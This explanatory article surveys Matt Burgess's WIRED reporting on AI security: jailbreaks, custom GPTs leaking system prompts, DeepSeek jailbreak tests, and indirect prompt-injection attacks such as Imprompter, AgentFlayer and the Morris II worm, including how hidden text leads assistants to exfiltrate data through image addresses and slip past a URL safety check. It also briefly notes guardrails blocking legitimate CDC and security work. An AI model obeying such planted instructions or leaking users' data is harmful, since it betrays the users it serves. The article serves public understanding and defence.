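# Matt Burgess's WIRED reporting on AI security

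## Who is Matt Burgess, and what does he report on?

Matt Burgess is a British journalist and a senior writer at WIRED, the American technology magazine, where he covers information security, privacy and data regulation. Some of his security reporting is about how users get chatbots such as ChatGPT to break their makers' rules, and how an outsider can plant text that makes a chatbot act against its user's interests. Both problems became more serious once companies began to connect chatbots to email, stored files and household devices, because an attacker who manipulates the chatbot can then reach those too. The descriptions of his articles here are based on other writers' summaries and quotations of them, and on the research he covered.

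### Career and beat

Burgess has a journalism degree from the University of Sheffield, according to his contributor page at 1619 Education. Early in his career he covered news from the West Midlands and beyond for national newspapers, and he was deputy editor of Factor, a technology website and digital magazine. At WIRED he was a staff writer, acting commissioning editor, senior editor and deputy digital editor before joining the security desk as a senior writer in October 2021. Ahmed (2021), in *Burgess to become Wired senior writer*, listed his subjects there as data, privacy, surveillance and regulation.

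In 2012, Burgess set up FOI Directory, a website with contact details for more than 10,000 public authorities, according to his author's note in Irish Tech News. FOI stands for freedom of information, the laws that let people request documents from public bodies. He also wrote a guide for journalists in the UK on using those laws.

AI is only one part of what Burgess covers. In November 2025, Burgess (2025) described his beat on his Bluesky profile as "Cybercrime, privacy, surveillance, and more", and his posts that month were about court affidavits on compounds where trafficked people run online scams. According to one affidavit, a single compound had at least 79 Starlink satellite dishes on its roofs.

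### The 2021 guide to AI

Burgess was still deputy digital editor when Random House Business published *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Burgess's 208-page paperback in a series of pocket-sized WIRED guides. The publisher presents it as a one-stop explanation of what AI is, how it works and where it might go. According to the publisher's description, the book covers topics ranging from voice recognition and self-driving cars to whether machines can become as intelligent as humans. The description also says that machine learning has a "darker side", in that the technology is open to hacking, it tends to discriminate against particular groups, and governments may misuse it.

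The reviewer for Irish Tech News thought the book achieved its purpose. It covers the main developments of the past 60 years in a small space, and the reviewer recommended it to new or general readers as a primer to read before Cade Metz's deeper book on the same subject. Some Goodreads readers were harsher, though 98 of the book's 153 ratings there are four or five stars. One called it "rather basic" and advised anyone who already knew the field to skip it. Another found it useful for complete beginners but "without any depth", and a third thought Hannah Fry's *Hello World* handled the same issues more sensitively. These comments are only a line or two long, so they carry less weight than a full review. They largely agree with Irish Tech News that the book is a primer, but disagree about whether a primer was worth having.

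The guide came out on 25 March 2021, about twenty months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it could not discuss the product that now dominates his AI security coverage. The three harms the publisher listed still describe his later reporting fairly well, although one of them changed considerably.

"This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life", which Burgess wrote with Evaline Schot and Gabriel Geiger, covers both discrimination and misuse by governments. It was part of a joint investigation by WIRED and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports into the software that European governments use to predict welfare fraud. Lighthouse had obtained the code, training data and technical documentation for one such system, which the city of Rotterdam used to flag people for investigation. This let the team rebuild and test the system, which outsiders can almost never do because the companies that sell such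 tools usually keep them secret as intellectual property. The investigation found the systems both inaccurate and unfair, according to Pocket's *How to Investigate an Algorithm*, a reading list with commentary by two WIRED journalists. The article also describes people the systems had scored, several of whom went through extreme stress and hardship under investigation before investigators cleared them months later.

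Nobody had hacked anything in Rotterdam. The harm came from a system doing the job its owner had given it.

Hacking is the item on the publisher's list that ChatGPT changed most. An older way to attack machine learning is data poisoning, or tampering with the data a system learns from. MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023) describes how Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, tested this with colleagues from Google, Nvidia and the startup Robust Intelligence. The team bought web domains for $60 and filled them with images of its choosing, which ended up in large training datasets. It found no sign that anyone had done this maliciously. Poisoning is slow, because the attacker has to wait for a developer to collect the bad data and train on it. An attacker can act faster against a chatbot by writing to it, because it takes instructions in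 ordinary language after its release.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

ChatGPT and its rivals run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and produce text in reply to a prompt. An LLM builds its reply by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Without restrictions, it could produce much that its developer would not want to publish, so developers add guardrails, which are the training, filters and rules meant to stop harmful output.

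A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its guardrails. One popular method in 2023 was role-play, in which the user asks the chatbot to answer as a different AI model that doesn't have to follow the rules. MIT Technology Review reported that people used such prompts to make ChatGPT endorse conspiracy theories or suggest shoplifting. Fiction can also work as a jailbreak, since a chatbot may refuse a dangerous request and then supply the same details in a made-up story, as the security technologist Bruce Schneier points out in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

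Prompt injection is input that makes an AI application follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. The term dates from 2022. For example, a developer might instruct an LLM to translate whatever follows into French. If a user then enters an order to ignore that instruction and print a boast about having hacked the tool, the model may well print the boast. It receives the developer's instruction and the user's text as a single sequence and can't reliably distinguish instructions from text to translate. Schneier compares this to a drive-through customer who orders a burger and also tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer, which no worker would do.

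In both of those examples, the attacker is the person talking to the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instruction in a web page, an email, a document or other material, and it takes effect when someone else has the system read that material. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, tried a harmless version on Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. He added a line to his online biography asking Bing to include the word "cow" somewhere in its output, in white text that software could read but people could not see. GPT-4, the model underlying the chatbot, later wrote a biography of him that credited him with several awards, "but unfortunately none for his work with cows".

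The joke puts the user in a very different position from someone attempting a jailbreak. A person who asks a chatbot to play a character without rules knows what they are doing and wants the result, and any harm falls on the developer or whoever the user goes on to target. Asking for a short biography of Narayanan is an ordinary request. The user can't see the white text and has no reason to suspect that a third party influenced the answer. Advice to be careful is of little use to them because they did nothing careless.

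A different hidden sentence could cost the same user money. Kai Greshake, a security researcher at the German company Sequire Technology, hid a prompt on his own website and then opened the site in Microsoft's Edge browser, which had the Bing chatbot built in. The chatbot began writing as a Microsoft employee offering discounted Microsoft products and tried to get the user's credit card details. The user only had to visit the page. For the user, indirect prompt injection is plainly worse than a jailbreak, but that doesn't make jailbreaks the smaller problem for society, since a jailbroken model can help someone harm many other people.

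What an attacker can gain depends on what the chatbot can do. In March 2023 OpenAI began letting other companies build ChatGPT into products that browse and interact with the internet, and startups used this to develop assistants that book flights or put meetings in calendars. These assistants are AI agents, systems that can take actions as well as answer. A connector lets a chatbot read a user's data in another service. OpenAI's Connectors link ChatGPT to services such as Gmail and Microsoft 365, according to The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data*. A hidden instruction to a chatbot that can only write text may mislead the reader, but if the chatbot has a connector, the same kind of instruction may lead to exfiltration, which means sending private data out of a system to an attacker.

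Writers on the subject define "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" differently. MIT Technology Review used "prompt injections" for prompts that make a model drop its guardrails, which is closer to a jailbreak, and Schneier's definition covers both. Simon Willison, the software developer who popularised the term "prompt injection", uses it for attacks that exploit a model's failure to separate trusted instructions from other text, and uses "jailbreak" for getting round a model's safeguards. His narrower usage is more helpful for reading Burgess because it helps readers track who is attacking whom.

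### His main AI security stories

Independent posts name Burgess as the writer of the May 2023 and October 2024 articles below. Write-ups of the other three credit WIRED without making clear who wrote them.

- 2023: "The Hacking of ChatGPT Is Just Getting Started", on jailbreaks and prompt injection against ChatGPT and its rivals. SoS-VO, a website for security researchers, summarised it under the same title.
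- 25 May 2023: "The Security Hole at the Heart of ChatGPT and Bing", on prompt injection. The forum moderator ronjor (2023) posted the headline three days later with Burgess's name and the date.
- By early March 2024: "Here Come the AI Worms", on Morris II, a self-copying prompt that spreads between AI email assistants. Rigby summarised the article for SoS-VO, and IT Brew's *AI worms demonstrate new kind of cyberattack* (2024) noted that the researchers had shared their work exclusively with WIRED.
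- October 2024: an article on a disguised prompt that makes a chatbot pick out personal details from a user's chats and send them away. Willison (2024), in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*, credits it to Burgess.
- August 2025: an article on calendar invitations that hijack Google's Gemini assistant and, through it, the devices in a smart home. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* credits the report to WIRED, and OECD's *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025) dates the incident to 6 August.

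## What did his stories show about chatbots' guardrails?

Three of Burgess's stories are about people who tried to get past chatbots' guardrails and nearly always succeeded. The stories date from 2023 to early 2025, and companies have since replaced the models involved several times. In tests from 2026, some guardrails held up well and others barely worked.

### GPT-4 and the "universal" jailbreak

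OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Alex Polyakov, chief executive of the security company Adversa AI, got it to write phishing emails and support violence in just a couple of hours, according to SoS-VO's summary of "The Hacking of ChatGPT Is Just Getting Started". He also built a jailbreak he called "universal", which worked on GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing chat, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

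The second claim matters more, because a jailbreak that works on four companies' chatbots probably exploits a weakness they share, while one that works on a single chatbot may only reflect its developer's mistake. Adversa AI's *Universal LLM Jailbreak*, dated 13 April 2023, offers less evidence than its name suggests. The firm mostly tested a single request, for instructions on hotwiring a car, and published the replies. Bing answered that request without a jailbreak, so Adversa switched to asking for help making drugs, which Bing refused until the firm applied the jailbreak. Adversa gave no success rates. It described the work as a proof of concept and said that Claude had resisted many methods that worked easily on ChatGPT.

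Academics soon produced better evidence that attacks carry over from one model to another. Fredrikson, Kolter, Zou and Wang developed an attack on freely available models and then tried it on ChatGPT. To their surprise it worked, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, and it also worked on Bard and Claude. So an attacker could practise on a small public model before turning to a large commercial one.

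Other people wrote jailbreaks for fun. In early 2023 Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, set up Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors could post jailbreaks, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. Albert said in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) that getting a forbidden answer felt like unlocking the next level. He had used jailbreaks to get directions for building weapons, but also to get what he considered better imitations of Hemingway. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, used one to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a basketball tournament, though it picked the wrong team.

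Albert's collection gives a rough measure of how much OpenAI had improved its guardrails. He told VentureBeat that fewer than 10% of the jailbreaks he had catalogued for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 still worked on GPT-4, but that he then devised a new one in about a day. OpenAI had blocked most of the known attacks without fixing whatever made them possible. Albert said that jailbreaks usually kept working until OpenAI trained the model further or replaced it. OpenAI told Metz that it encouraged people to test its models' limits and learned from the results, though it might ban users who kept breaking its rules.

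Neither Albert nor Adversa thought the forbidden answers were the main problem. Albert called the safety concerns about GPT-4 "overplayed", and Adversa conceded that people could find car-theft instructions online anyway. But Adversa argued that the same weakness would become dangerous once businesses relied on these models. Custom GPTs soon provided a modest example, because they held material their makers wanted to keep private.

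### Custom GPTs that gave away their instructions

In late 2023 OpenAI began letting people make their own versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs, without writing code. The maker writes instructions, known as a system prompt, and can upload files for the chatbot to consult. WIRED's "OpenAI's Custom Chatbots Are Leaking Their Secrets", published on 29 November 2023 according to Adversa AI's *Towards Secure AI Week 48*, covered the exposure of both the instructions and the files.

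*Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (Yu, Shu and colleagues, 2023) measured how common the problem was. The team, mostly from Northwestern University, tested 216 custom GPTs, 16 made by OpenAI and 200 by others. They first queried an OpenAI interface that disclosed details hidden from ordinary users, such as the names and sizes of uploaded files. They then asked each chatbot for its instructions, and for its files if it had any, making up to three attempts. They got the instructions from 210 of the 216 (97.2%) and got files in all 24 cases where they tried. Some of those instructions included an order not to share them.

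Makers could add a longer warning telling the chatbot to refuse such requests. To test such warnings, four of the researchers, all experienced at jailbreaking, each attacked four protected chatbots with up to ten tries apiece. They succeeded in 13 of the 16 combinations. All three failures were attempts to get instructions from a chatbot without a code interpreter, the tool that lets ChatGPT run programs. The paper's main text reports that the experts got past the warnings in every case, but its results table shows the three failures. Turning off the code interpreter helped protect instructions but not files, which all four experts obtained either way.

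The leaks also affected real products. InfoQ's *Custom GPTs from OpenAI May Leak Sensitive Information* (2024) reports that Zuhayeer Musa made a custom GPT for the website Levels.fyi using some of the company's data, and soon found that the source file was leaking. OpenAI told WIRED that it was constantly working to make its models "safer and more robust against adversarial attacks, including prompt injections". It closed off the interface the Northwestern team had used and patched flaws Adversa had reported.

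Those repairs didn't solve the general problem. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025), Ogundoyin and colleagues found that 88.5% to 95.3% of custom GPTs leaked their instructions, depending on the category. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) gives the overall figure as 92.2% of 14,904 chatbots. That is slightly below Northwestern's 97.2%, but the two teams used different prompts and samples, so the difference isn't good evidence of progress.

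Hidden instructions are a poor place for secrets because the model has to read those instructions in every conversation to follow them. A line telling the model not to reveal a secret is just another instruction, which a user's prompt may override.

Research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which Willison (2026) discusses on his blog, helps explain why. Developers label each piece of text with its source, but the researchers found that its style influences models more than the label does. Text that resembled a model's own private reasoning could override the model's training. When the researchers reworded such text without changing its meaning, the average success rate of their attacks fell from 61% to 10%.

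Conventional software can store a password where users' requests never reach it, and can check who is asking before releasing anything. The maker of a custom GPT can get similar protection only by leaving the secret out of the GPT's instructions and files.

### DeepSeek's 50 failures

In January 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 and had reportedly cost far less to train. Burgess covered a safety test of R1 by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and the networking company Cisco. The Cisco researchers came from Robust Intelligence, the startup from the data poisoning study, which Cisco had since bought.

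The team drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful behaviours that includes cybercrime, misinformation and illegal activities. These were the harmful requests themselves, although Fortune (2025) described them as common jailbreak prompts. A program then searched for a jailbreak that would get each request answered, and it succeeded with all 50. The assessment cost less than $50.

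Cisco compared DeepSeek with OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* reported that the attack succeeded on 26% of requests to o1 and 36% of those to Claude. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* reported that the worst of the others failed 96% of the time. One reader commented under Cisco's post that Llama and GPT-4o hadn't done much better than DeepSeek.

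Fifty requests are enough to show that R1 was very weak against this attack. If the true failure rate across HarmBench had been 90%, a random sample of 50 would have produced a 100% failure rate only about once in 200 tries. But the sample is too small to measure small differences between models. The gap between 96% and 100% is two requests, and the gap between o1 and Claude is five. R1 clearly did worse than o1, but we can't conclude from this test that it was worse than every other model.

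It also covered one version of the model and one method of attack. In 2024, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL had adapted their attacks to each model and reached a 100% success rate against many leading models, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to EPFL's *Can we convince AI to answer harmful requests?*. A failure rate therefore depends on the attacker's method as well as the model.

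Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The experiment can't support that claim, because it compared finished models that differed in many other ways. Another reader pointed out that DeepSeek may have put little effort into guardrails.

SecurityWeek's article includes no reply from DeepSeek to the Cisco test. It says DeepSeek fixed a separate flaw, which had exposed the model's system prompt, after researchers notified the company.

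DeepSeek's later guardrails were better at blocking direct requests but still failed against simple attacks. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tried harmful requests on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026. The model refused every one when they asked directly. With three simple attacks, they succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject they tested. One attack was a jailbreak already posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so it can't fix the copies that people already have.

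### Testers who also sell protection

Adversa and Cisco both sell AI security. Adversa ends its post on its universal jailbreak by offering to help businesses that use AI. Cisco said its DeepSeek test used methods similar to those in its AI Defense product, and urged companies to buy "third-party guardrails". Press coverage also helps sell these services. In its digest of the custom GPT story, Adversa calls Polyakov's insights "crucial", on a page that invites readers to book a demo.

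Such firms gain more from publicising a failure than from reporting that a chatbot behaved well, so their announcements don't reliably show how common failures are. The failures can still be real. University researchers reached similar results on jailbreaks that carry over between models and on leaky custom GPTs, and FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the 2026 DeepSeek test, found much the same weakness as Cisco. The firms' advice deserves more suspicion than their measurements. Cisco's report, for example, recommends third-party guardrails but doesn't test any.

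### How well guardrails hold in 2026

Some models now have much stronger guardrails than others. In July 2026 FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 each cost less than $300 to jailbreak, while the guardrails of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the jailbreak attempts. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), described the difference between the models as hundredfold.

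The best guardrails have also become much harder to bypass. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but finding one for biological misuse took its experts 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours across several generations of models. The extra time is an obstacle for a casual user, though probably not for a skilled and patient one.

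In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its requests triggered safeguards on all four, which refused, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators then got around those safeguards with common techniques and obtained a feasible attack plan from each chatbot in under 12 hours. Two of the plans used car bombs and two targeted the electrical grid. None of the information was new, but the chatbots assembled it in hours, while the GAO would have expected the work to take weeks or months.

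The GAO and FAR.AI tests measured different things, which may explain why Claude and ChatGPT failed the GAO's test while their models held up in FAR.AI's. The GAO needed only one usable plan from each chatbot, whereas FAR.AI looked for jailbreaks that worked reliably. The tests also covered different subjects, and AISI found that only certain models and certain kinds of harmful request had become harder to jailbreak. A chatbot with strong protection against questions about biological weapons may still answer questions about bombs or rifles.

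Cisco's researchers got past the guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, even on biological weapons. They tested 15 models from five companies, with success rates from 8% to 88%, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026).

Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. A fix may also not last long. In June 2026 the British security firm Mindgard said it had got ChatGPT to produce violent and sexualised images by slightly changing a widely known prompt. OpenAI added safeguards, but Mindgard's researchers said they then found other ways round them, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без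 прямих вказівок* (2026). Albert had described the same cycle three years earlier.

Stricter guardrails also hinder legitimate work. Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, The Next Web reported. In cybersecurity, people sometimes disagree about whether a guardrail has failed. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and another model, apparently because of a jailbreak, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report, said that Fable had refused to review some flawed code for security problems but had fixed it when asked. Testers then turned the fixes into working test scripts by hand. In comments that Willison quotes, Moussouris said this was not a jailbreak, because defenders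 need the model to find and fix flaws.

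## How can an email or document turn an AI assistant against its user?

When an AI assistant summarises an email, its LLM receives its instructions and the email as one stream of text, so whoever wrote the email may be able to direct the assistant. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers demonstrated this with web pages, emails, shared documents and calendar invitations.

### Hidden text in a web page

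In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection and tried it on Microsoft's Bing Chat. With the user's permission, the chatbot could read whatever page was open in the Edge browser. The researchers hid instructions in pages on their own computers so nobody else would come across them.

In one test, the hidden text told the chatbot to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about the user's plans and job. When the user mentioned being a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it urged the user to click a link with a scrambled version of the name in the address. Clicking would have sent the name to the attacker. The hidden text had specified only the goal, and the model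 improvised the conversation. Greshake explains on his website that the user didn't have to ask about the page, only talk to Bing Chat while it was open.

At the time, Bing Chat ended a conversation if the user typed in a jailbreak, but Microsoft's filter didn't stop the same kind of prompt when the chatbot read it on a web page.

The team also built mock applications to test the kinds of products that companies were only starting to release. A mock email assistant read a malicious message, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded it to them. Another assistant saved part of an attack in its long-term memory. After the researchers reset it, it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall their last conversation and it read the attack again. These applications ran on prepared content, so the tests show that a model will follow such instructions, but not that a finished product would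 allow this. An attack on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, worked in small examples but much less well in larger programs.

### Imprompter

Imprompter, the subject of Burgess's October 2024 story, took personal details from conversations with a commercial chatbot.

The attack works because chat software automatically fetches images linked in a model's reply. An attacker can have the model write personal details into the image's address, and the request for the image then sends those details to the attacker's server. The image in this case was a single transparent pixel, so the user saw what looked like an empty reply.

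Few people would paste in an instruction that openly asked for this, so Fu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Imprompter*, found a way to disguise it. Their program started with a plain instruction and repeatedly changed its wording to find versions that a person couldn't understand but that still made the model write the right link. The results were jumbles of symbols and word fragments from several languages. Burgess, in a passage quoted by Marcus in *When it comes to security, LLMs are like Swiss cheese*, reported Fu's hypothesis that models learn relationships between pieces of text that go beyond natural language.

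The program needs access to a model's internal values, which companies usually keep private. The researchers therefore worked on models that anyone can download, similar to those behind Mistral's LeChat and the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM, and then tried the finished prompts on the real products. Each prompt for a simpler version of the attack, which stole keywords, took 6 to 27 hours to produce.

The researchers tested the theft of personal details on 49 real conversations about job, visa and similar applications, replacing any details that had been removed with invented ones. They developed the attack on 24 of these and tested it on the other 25. The reported success rate of nearly 80% means that about 80% of the items the attack sent were personal details. Each conversation contained 7.4 personal details on average, and the attack found only about half of them, though half the details in a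 visa application would still be plenty for a fraudster. LeChat produced a working link more than 90% of the time, while one of the two prompts the team tried on ChatGLM extracted nothing useful.

The victim has to receive the prompt somehow. Burgess reported the researchers' suggestion that people might paste it in if they believed it would improve their CV, since many websites offer ready-made prompts. One of Marcus's readers objected that a cautious user would avoid gibberish as they would a suspicious link. That seems right for the text version, but the researchers also hid instructions in ordinary-looking pictures, which they tested only on a small model on their own machines.

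Mistral responded by restricting the images LeChat could display, according to Willison, who thinks every chat interface should do the same. The fix blocks this leak however well an attacker disguises the instruction, but the model can still follow the instruction, and an attacker could look for another way to get the data out. In tests on a downloadable model related to ChatGLM, Fu and colleagues had already used a web-browsing tool instead of an image.

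### AgentFlayer and Google Drive

Imprompter could steal only what was in the conversation, but connectors gave attackers a way to reach files the user had never mentioned to the chatbot. In August 2025, researchers at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, showed how one document could make ChatGPT search a victim's Google Drive and send out what it found. They called the attack AgentFlayer.

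According to *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025), the document looked like a company's policy on meetings but also contained about 300 words of instructions in tiny white text. When the user asked ChatGPT for a summary, it read the hidden instructions, which were to search the user's Drive for API keys (the passwords that programs use to access online services) and then put them into the address of an image, as in Imprompter.

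OpenAI had anticipated the last step, so ChatGPT checked whether an image's address was safe before displaying it. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how this check blocked the first attempt. The researchers then moved their image to Microsoft's Azure cloud storage, which passed the check even though anyone can rent space there. Azure can log every request for a stored file, including any extra information in the address, so the stolen keys appeared in the attacker's log.

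Descriptions of the attack differ on how much the victim had to do. In Zenity Labs' example, the victim uploads the file to ChatGPT. The Decoder reported that an attacker could share the document with the victim, and that the victim didn't need to do anything. But in The Decoder's example, the user asks ChatGPT to summarise a meeting, and that request leads it to the document. "Zero-click" here means that the victim doesn't click on anything suspicious, though they still have to use the assistant.

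OpenAI quickly patched the flaw that Zenity demonstrated. The attack could send out only small amounts of data, not whole documents, but even a small leak is serious if it includes a password.

The patch dealt with a problem OpenAI had met before. The security blog Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes other ways to bypass the same check, which its author reported to OpenAI in October 2024. The author added that OpenAI had known about the root cause for more than two years. In another attack, the security firm Radware used a malicious email to make ChatGPT leak data when the user asked for help with Gmail. According to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*, a version that used a shared file could also alter the chatbot's memory, so that it kept leaking information in later conversations. Greshake's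 team had shown this in a mock application in 2023.

### Morris II

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to another. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi made one out of a prompt in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024). They named it Morris II after the first internet worm, which a Cornell student released in 1988. WIRED covered Morris II in "Here Come the AI Worms".

Morris II has three parts:

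- **Replication:** The prompt makes the model repeat the prompt in its own output.
- **Harmful action:** The prompt also makes the model do something for the attacker, such as adding phone numbers and addresses from the user's other emails to a reply.
- **Spread:** The email assistant sends that output to someone else, whose assistant then reads it.

The spread depends on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common design in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the request. The researchers' assistant stored every email its user sent or received. When a new message arrived, it retrieved the most relevant old ones to help the model write a reply. An attacker's email would stay in storage until someone else wrote about a related subject. The assistant might then retrieve it, and the model would write a reply containing the user's private data and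 the attacker's prompt. The recipient's assistant would store that reply, and the process could start again.

To avoid releasing a worm, the researchers attacked an application they had written themselves, on virtual machines on their own laptops, with their own emails. They tested data theft on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, using 50 messages from one researcher's academic account. The results depended on how many old emails the assistant retrieved. With five or ten, both models copied the prompt and leaked data whenever they received the malicious email, but the assistant retrieved that email only 5% to 10% of the time, so the worm spread about once in every 10 to 20 incoming messages. With 20 to 30 old emails, Gemini received the malicious one more often but followed its instructions less reliably, and the worm spread once in every two to five messages. With 35 or more, Gemini's success rate at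 copying the prompt and leaking data fell to 30% or less. The researchers counted a leak as successful if it contained even one correct item.

The researchers used a third model, LLaVA, to test a version of the attack hidden in a picture. LLaVA had classified a shop's promotional email as spam. After they made tiny changes to the picture in the email, LLaVA marked the email for forwarding, and the application sent it to contacts LLaVA had chosen. This test was easier than a real attack would be, because the researchers had full access to the model and had written the email application.

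The researchers call Morris II the first worm aimed at connected generative AI applications. This is debatable because Greshake and colleagues' mock email assistant had already forwarded a malicious prompt to its user's contacts. Morris II added measurements and a more realistic way to spread. A later version of the study used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose emails researchers often use. In one set-up, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which treats the result as proof that such a worm is feasible.

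Cohen and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about their findings before publishing, although they didn't think Morris II resulted from a bug in either company's service. Google classified the behaviour as intended on 30 January 2024. After further emails, its AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them, asked to meet the researchers to discuss the impact on Gemini and possible defences.

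### Have AI worms appeared in the wild?

Cohen and colleagues predicted that AI worms would appear in real products within a few years, "maybe even in the next two-three years". Counted from March 2024, the shorter estimate falls between March 2026 and March 2027. They argued that attackers already had the tools they needed, that companies were rapidly adding AI to connected products, and that attacks only get better.

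Researchers have built more worms. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes attacks that spread between different AI agent platforms and were tested in controlled research environments. The paper cites another worm, ClawWorm, which Zhang, Wei and colleagues presented earlier in 2026 as a self-spreading attack on LLM agents.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different danger, a worm that uses its own LLM to examine each target and devise an attack to suit it. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of methods for breaking into computers and fails if none of them works on a machine. The researchers built an adaptive worm and tested it inside a contained virtual network. The LLM is the attacker's tool, and the victim doesn't need to use an AI assistant. The escape of such a worm would be alarming, but it wouldn't fulfil a prediction about prompts that spread from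 one assistant to another.

A successful prompt injection against a real product is a worm only if it copies itself. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) examines 36 studies and real incidents involving LLM products in use. It divides attacks into seven stages: getting the prompt in, jailbreaking the model, exploring what it can reach, staying in its memory, receiving new orders, spreading, and achieving the attacker's goal. At least 21 attacks went through four or more stages according to the abstract, or at least 15 according to the introduction. Either figure supports the paper's argument that prompt injection has grown more elaborate since 2022, when it mostly meant getting a chatbot to say something silly. But an attack can go through four stages without spreading.

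None of these studies documents a prompt worm spreading among assistants used by the public. On this evidence, the prediction hasn't come true yet, though it has until March 2027. The researchers were right that companies would connect AI to far more of their products. Worms may lag behind data theft because they depend on more failures. AgentFlayer needed one assistant to fail once, whereas Morris II needs a series of assistants that store incoming messages and send replies without anyone checking them. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that a person who reads each reply before sending it could notice the copied prompt and stop the worm. That protection will weaken as more people let agents send messages unsupervised.

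### Can companies fix it?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has called prompt injection "dangerously misunderstood" and stressed that it differs from SQL injection, according to Brodt and colleagues. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands where a website expects ordinary data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately. LLMs have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data, and Brodt and colleagues consider this basic to how the models work. If they are right, companies can block particular attacks but can't expect a single patch to remove the weakness.

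Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, hid instructions for Google's Gemini in emails, shared documents and calendar invitations. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, it also read the instructions hidden in the invitation. The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks on their own accounts, including deleting appointments, stealing emails and streaming video of the user through Zoom. In an apartment in Tel Aviv, they got Gemini to operate smart home devices. They told WIRED that this might be the first time an attack on a generative AI system had physical consequences, according to BGR's *Hackers Used An Infected Calendar Invite To Hack Gemini*.

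The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. In its reply that June, Google described the techniques as "theoretical", although the researchers had carried them out on working products and recorded them on video. Google also made Gemini ask for confirmation before more sensitive actions, tightened its handling of web links and added software to detect malicious prompts.

Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk, and estimated that defences could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. These ratings combine judgements about how much harm an attack could do and how easy it would be, so they don't measure how often attacks would still succeed. Google said it had validated its defences through extensive internal testing, but its statement in the paper gives no success rates.

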